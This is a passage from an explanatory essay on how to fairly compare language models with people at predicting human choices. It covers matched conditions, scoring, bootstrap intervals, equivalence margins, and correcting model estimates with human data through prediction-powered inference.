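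The answer format can disadvantage either side, as tokens disadvantaged people in the word-guessing contests. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study that asked models which of two sentences was better English and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the models' explicit answers did.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone takes the idea of a "species-fair" comparison from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their clumsiness hid what they knew. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract might have prevented it from speaking, but it still failed to learn the grammar. To compare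 people and machines, Firestone suggests putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or adapting the task to each. Both can handle a question that gives two options and asks for a probability.

The format of the prediction then determines which score to use. Accuracy suits predictions that name an option, the Brier score or log loss suits probabilities, and total variation distance suits estimated shares. The researcher should choose the main score before seeing the results, because whether people or models do better often depends on the score.

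Both sides should also have the same number of attempts. If the model answers 50 times and each person answers once, averaging improves only the model's score. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing similar numbers of answers from models and people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) asks researchers to state whether a human score is an average or a majority vote. To compare pooled predictions in the invented study, the researcher could take the majority of three people and the majority of three model answers for each choice, which would require 300 human predictors instead of 100. The model may gain less from pooling because its answers share more errors, but that is a real difference between models and people rather than a flaw in the design.

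### Getting the best from both

A comparison favours the model if the human predictors rush through a survey for a flat fee. They should therefore have a practice round with feedback and earn a bonus for accuracy, and the model's prompt should include the same practice questions with their answers. Published reports seldom describe human baselines in enough detail for readers to check these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, researchers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's.

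The model needs reasonable prompting, or researchers may attribute errors caused by a bad prompt to the model itself. Millière and Rathkopf liken answering directly to doing mental arithmetic, and reasoning step by step to using pen and paper. Role-play is especially sensitive to wording. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites evidence that a simulated participant's behaviour depends on the persona, phrasing, order of options and response format.

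No prompt is best for every kind of experiment. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 human experiments and ran them on ten models, describing the participants in four different ways. They scored how often the simulation would be expected to support the same conclusion as the human study. For Gemini 3 Flash, giving participants a backstory raised this score from 0.50 to 0.67 in experiments on individual thinking but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in strategic games.

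A researcher should choose a prompt using separate pilot questions. If she tries five prompts on the test questions and reports the best one, some of its success will be luck. This is like letting people take the test five times and keep their best score.

Human predictors should also know the population they are predicting. A model might predict Taiwanese voters better than people in Ohio can because it has read more about Taiwan. That result would be weak evidence of how well people predict those they live among. In the invented study, the human predictors and the people they predict all come from the same panel.

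### New behaviour and simple rules

The choices have to be new to the model, because a model that saw them in training can seem to predict well when it is only recalling them. The safest record is one the researcher collects after the model's training data ends and keeps private until the model has answered, much like the unpublished experiments in the forecasting contests. According to a review cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, only one of 53 studies had compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

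Naive baselines show whether predictors gain anything from the information they are given. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models people's demographic details and had them answer survey questions as those people. They compared the models with several baselines. The simplest always gave the most common answer, another gave the most common answer among people with similar demographics, and two statistical methods learned from the same data. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the best language model and the demographic lookup were each right 58.9% of the time, and logistic regression was right 62.2% of the time. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries, the lookup scored 38.8% and the best language model 27.7%.

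Like the random forest, these baselines used other people's answers to the same questions, so the result doesn't show that people given only the demographics would have beaten the models. A researcher can make the comparison with the simplest rule fairer by telling both the human predictors and the model what share of the population gave each answer, as the Taiwanese study did for its models.

### How certain the gap is

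In the good predictor's results, the model scored 75% and people 74%. The 95% margin of error on this 1-point gap is probably larger than the roughly 1.1 points you'd get by treating all 12,000 choices as independent, because the same 60 questions appear over and over. If the model happens to be good at questions about refunds, 200 actors' answers to them aren't 200 separate pieces of evidence that it is good at predicting people.

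The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate how much the gap between the model's and people's scores depends on which questions and participants were sampled. In a study with 60 questions, the researcher draws 60 from that set at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She resamples the actors and the human predictors in the same way, then recalculates the gap. Throughout, she keeps the model's and people's predictions of the same choice together, so that a hard question affects both scores. She repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

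For example, if the gap between the model and people varies across questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test with 60 questions has a standard error of 15/√60, or about 1.9 points, from the choice of questions. Differences between the human predictors might raise the total standard error to about 2 points, which makes the margin of error about 4 points. Doubling the number of actors would hardly reduce that margin, but using 240 questions would nearly halve it.

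Chen and colleagues resampled individual answers and, as a check, whole respondents, but not questions. Their intervals therefore measure uncertainty only for the questions they used, and intervals for survey questions in general would probably be wider.

### What "as good as people" requires

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two predictors are equally good, because the smaller a study is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. If the study had only ten questions, the standard error would be about 4.7 points, and a model 8 points worse than people would not differ significantly from them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) addresses the same mistake in claims that a smaller version of a model is as good as the original, and it ruled out this interpretation before the tests began.

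An equivalence test requires the researcher to state in advance the smallest difference that would matter. If she chooses 3 points, she runs two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out the model being at least 3 points worse than people, and the other to check whether they rule out it being at least 3 points better. Passing both at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

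If the model is 1 point better than people, with a standard error of 2, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −2.3 to 4.3. The data rule out the model being 3 points worse, but not its being 3 points better. The researcher can say that the model is no worse than people by this standard (non-inferiority), but not that the two are equivalent. For most purposes, she wants to know whether the model is non-inferior.

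Equivalence tests need many questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a margin of 2 points on a set of 1,037 law school admission questions, but did not test for equivalence on the official exam because its 77 questions were too few. A real difference can also be too small to matter. In the puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026), four models' scores in English and Korean differed significantly, but by no more than 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin.

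The choice of margin is a judgment, and a generous one can make almost any model pass. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tie it to how much people disagree. Their test is for models that label data in place of people. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. The default margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement),

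so the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.8, the margin is 0.02, and if it is 0.4, the margin is 0.06. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When Omar and colleagues used each model's best prompting technique, this rose to 95.

The same idea can be used to set a margin for the invented study. Human predictors are wrong 26% of the time, and a tenth of that gives a margin of 2.6 points. The interval starts at −2.3, so the model just passes.

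Another option is to compare the model with each person separately, as in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which accepts a model if it passes against at least half of them. This can give a different result from comparing averages, because a few very careless people can lower the human average without affecting most of the individual comparisons.

### Skill and usefulness

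Equal conditions also hide some of a model's real advantages. It doesn't get tired after 120 questions, and it can answer each one 50 times for very little money. A company that wants to know which refund its customers will prefer has no reason to limit the model to one attempt. Equal conditions can restrict people too, since outside the study they could look things up or ask a colleague.

Skill and usefulness are separate questions, and a study can answer both if it reports the results separately. To measure skill, the researcher gives people and the model the same resources, such as facts, instructions and attempts. She doesn't try to equalise what the model has already learned from reading and people from living with others. To measure usefulness, she lets each side work as it would in practice and reports what each cost. Suppose the majority vote of 15 people is right 80% of the time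 and costs $300, while the model's best procedure is right 76% of the time and costs $1. The people's predictions are better, but whether they are worth the extra $299 depends on how much a wrong prediction would cost the company using them.

### When past agreement is enough

The invented study tests a model on 60 choices for which the researcher already has people's answers. Researchers disagree about whether good results on such a test justify using the model on new questions without asking people. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* presents the optimistic view of Jacy Anthis, who thinks models can help researchers run pilots and estimate sample sizes, but accepts that they generalise poorly to new settings. Centaur's developers go further, writing that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

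In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (February 2026), Jessica Hullman, David Broska, Huaman Sun and Aaron Shaw argue that agreement between a model and people in some studies can't guarantee valid results in others. In *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Hullman describes the pattern they object to, in which researchers reproduce some human results with a model and then argue that it could stand in for people more broadly. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists treating model data as human evidence as a fallacy.

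Hullman and colleagues take two conditions from Ludwig and colleagues (2025) for safely replacing people's answers with a model's. The model must not have trained on any of the scenarios that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The replacement must also not change the averages she uses to calculate her result.

The condition about averages is harder to meet, because even small errors can break it if they are related to a variable in the analysis. Suppose supporters of one party give $20 to a charity on average, and supporters of the other give $18. A model predicts $22 and $16, so it is only $2 off for each party. If the parties are equally large, it also gets the overall average right. But it predicts a difference of $6 between the parties, when the true difference is $2. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the 95% confidence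 intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found errors of this kind in their survey simulations. People's political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A researcher who used the models' answers to study political division would greatly overestimate it, even if the overall distribution looked right.

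Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, makes a formal case for substituting models for human respondents. He argues that a well-calibrated model can estimate average responses almost as well as possible if its training data represent the population. Under his assumptions, the only avoidable error is the model's bias. More training data of the same kind doesn't remove that bias, so researchers still need human answers to check whether it is small. Yang also excludes new kinds of experiment with no counterpart in the training data, which are often the ones researchers most want to predict. His argument therefore supports using a model to estimate averages on familiar questions after checking it against people, so he disagrees with Hullman and colleagues less than it first appears.

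A model's past agreement with people can support a limited claim about new cases. A researcher could list every version of a game that interests her, varying the number of players and the stakes, and test the model on a random sample of them. The model's accuracy on the sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, with an ordinary margin of error. Hullman and colleagues explain that this works even if the model has memorised some versions, as long as the researcher chose the prompt using a different sample. The estimate doesn't extend to games outside the list, and accurate predictions don't guarantee unbiased estimates of differences between groups.

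Using a model to choose which studies to run on people is less risky, because the people provide the final evidence, but it can still waste money. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 of 100 possible designs would show an effect in people. At those rates, screening with a model would keep 8 of those 10 and 75 of the other 90, so about 10% of the remaining designs would show an effect, the same share as before screening. The two rates may not come from the same model, and ranking designs by predicted effect size may work better than keeping every design with a significant predicted effect. But a researcher should know how often her model finds effects that people don't show before she uses it as a filter.

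### Correcting the model with human data

When a study needs an accurate result, Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the model's. Simulating more people doesn't help, because it only narrows the margin of error around the model's estimate. To avoid this false precision, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses human data to decide how many simulated answers to count, so that the margin of error is appropriately wide.

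Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate itself. The researcher asks a sample of people, has the model predict their answers, and also has it predict the answers of many more people from the same population. For an average, the formula is

estimate = people's average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the larger group).

Suppose 500 people rate their support for a policy at 52 out of 100 on average. The model's predictions average 60 for those 500 people and 58 for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 58) = 50. The model's average was 8 points too high for the 500 people whose ratings the researcher has, so she subtracts 8 from its average of 58 for the others. With λ = 0, she ignores the model and keeps 52. In practice, she chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless model gets almost no weight.

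The correction works even if the model is biased, but the two groups must come from the same population, or have known weights to adjust for the difference, and the model must not have been trained on the human sample. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka extend the approach to randomised experiments. They derive estimates of the treatment effect that are unbiased even in small samples, and provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions.

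Adding model predictions to human data has so far improved precision only modestly. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another study, on two large surveys with 100 human answers, the gain was at most 14%. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher with enough human data to correct the model reliably may not need the model's predictions.

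The size of the gain depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If there are many more predictions than people, and the predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, the best λ makes n people worth

n / (1 − r²).

A gain of 13% or 14% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The digital twins' average correlation of 0.197 would add only 4%, while a correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the value of the sample. Noise in people's answers also limits the gain. In Ahn and colleagues' data, even a perfect predictor could explain only 61% of the variance, so each person would count as at most 2.6 people.
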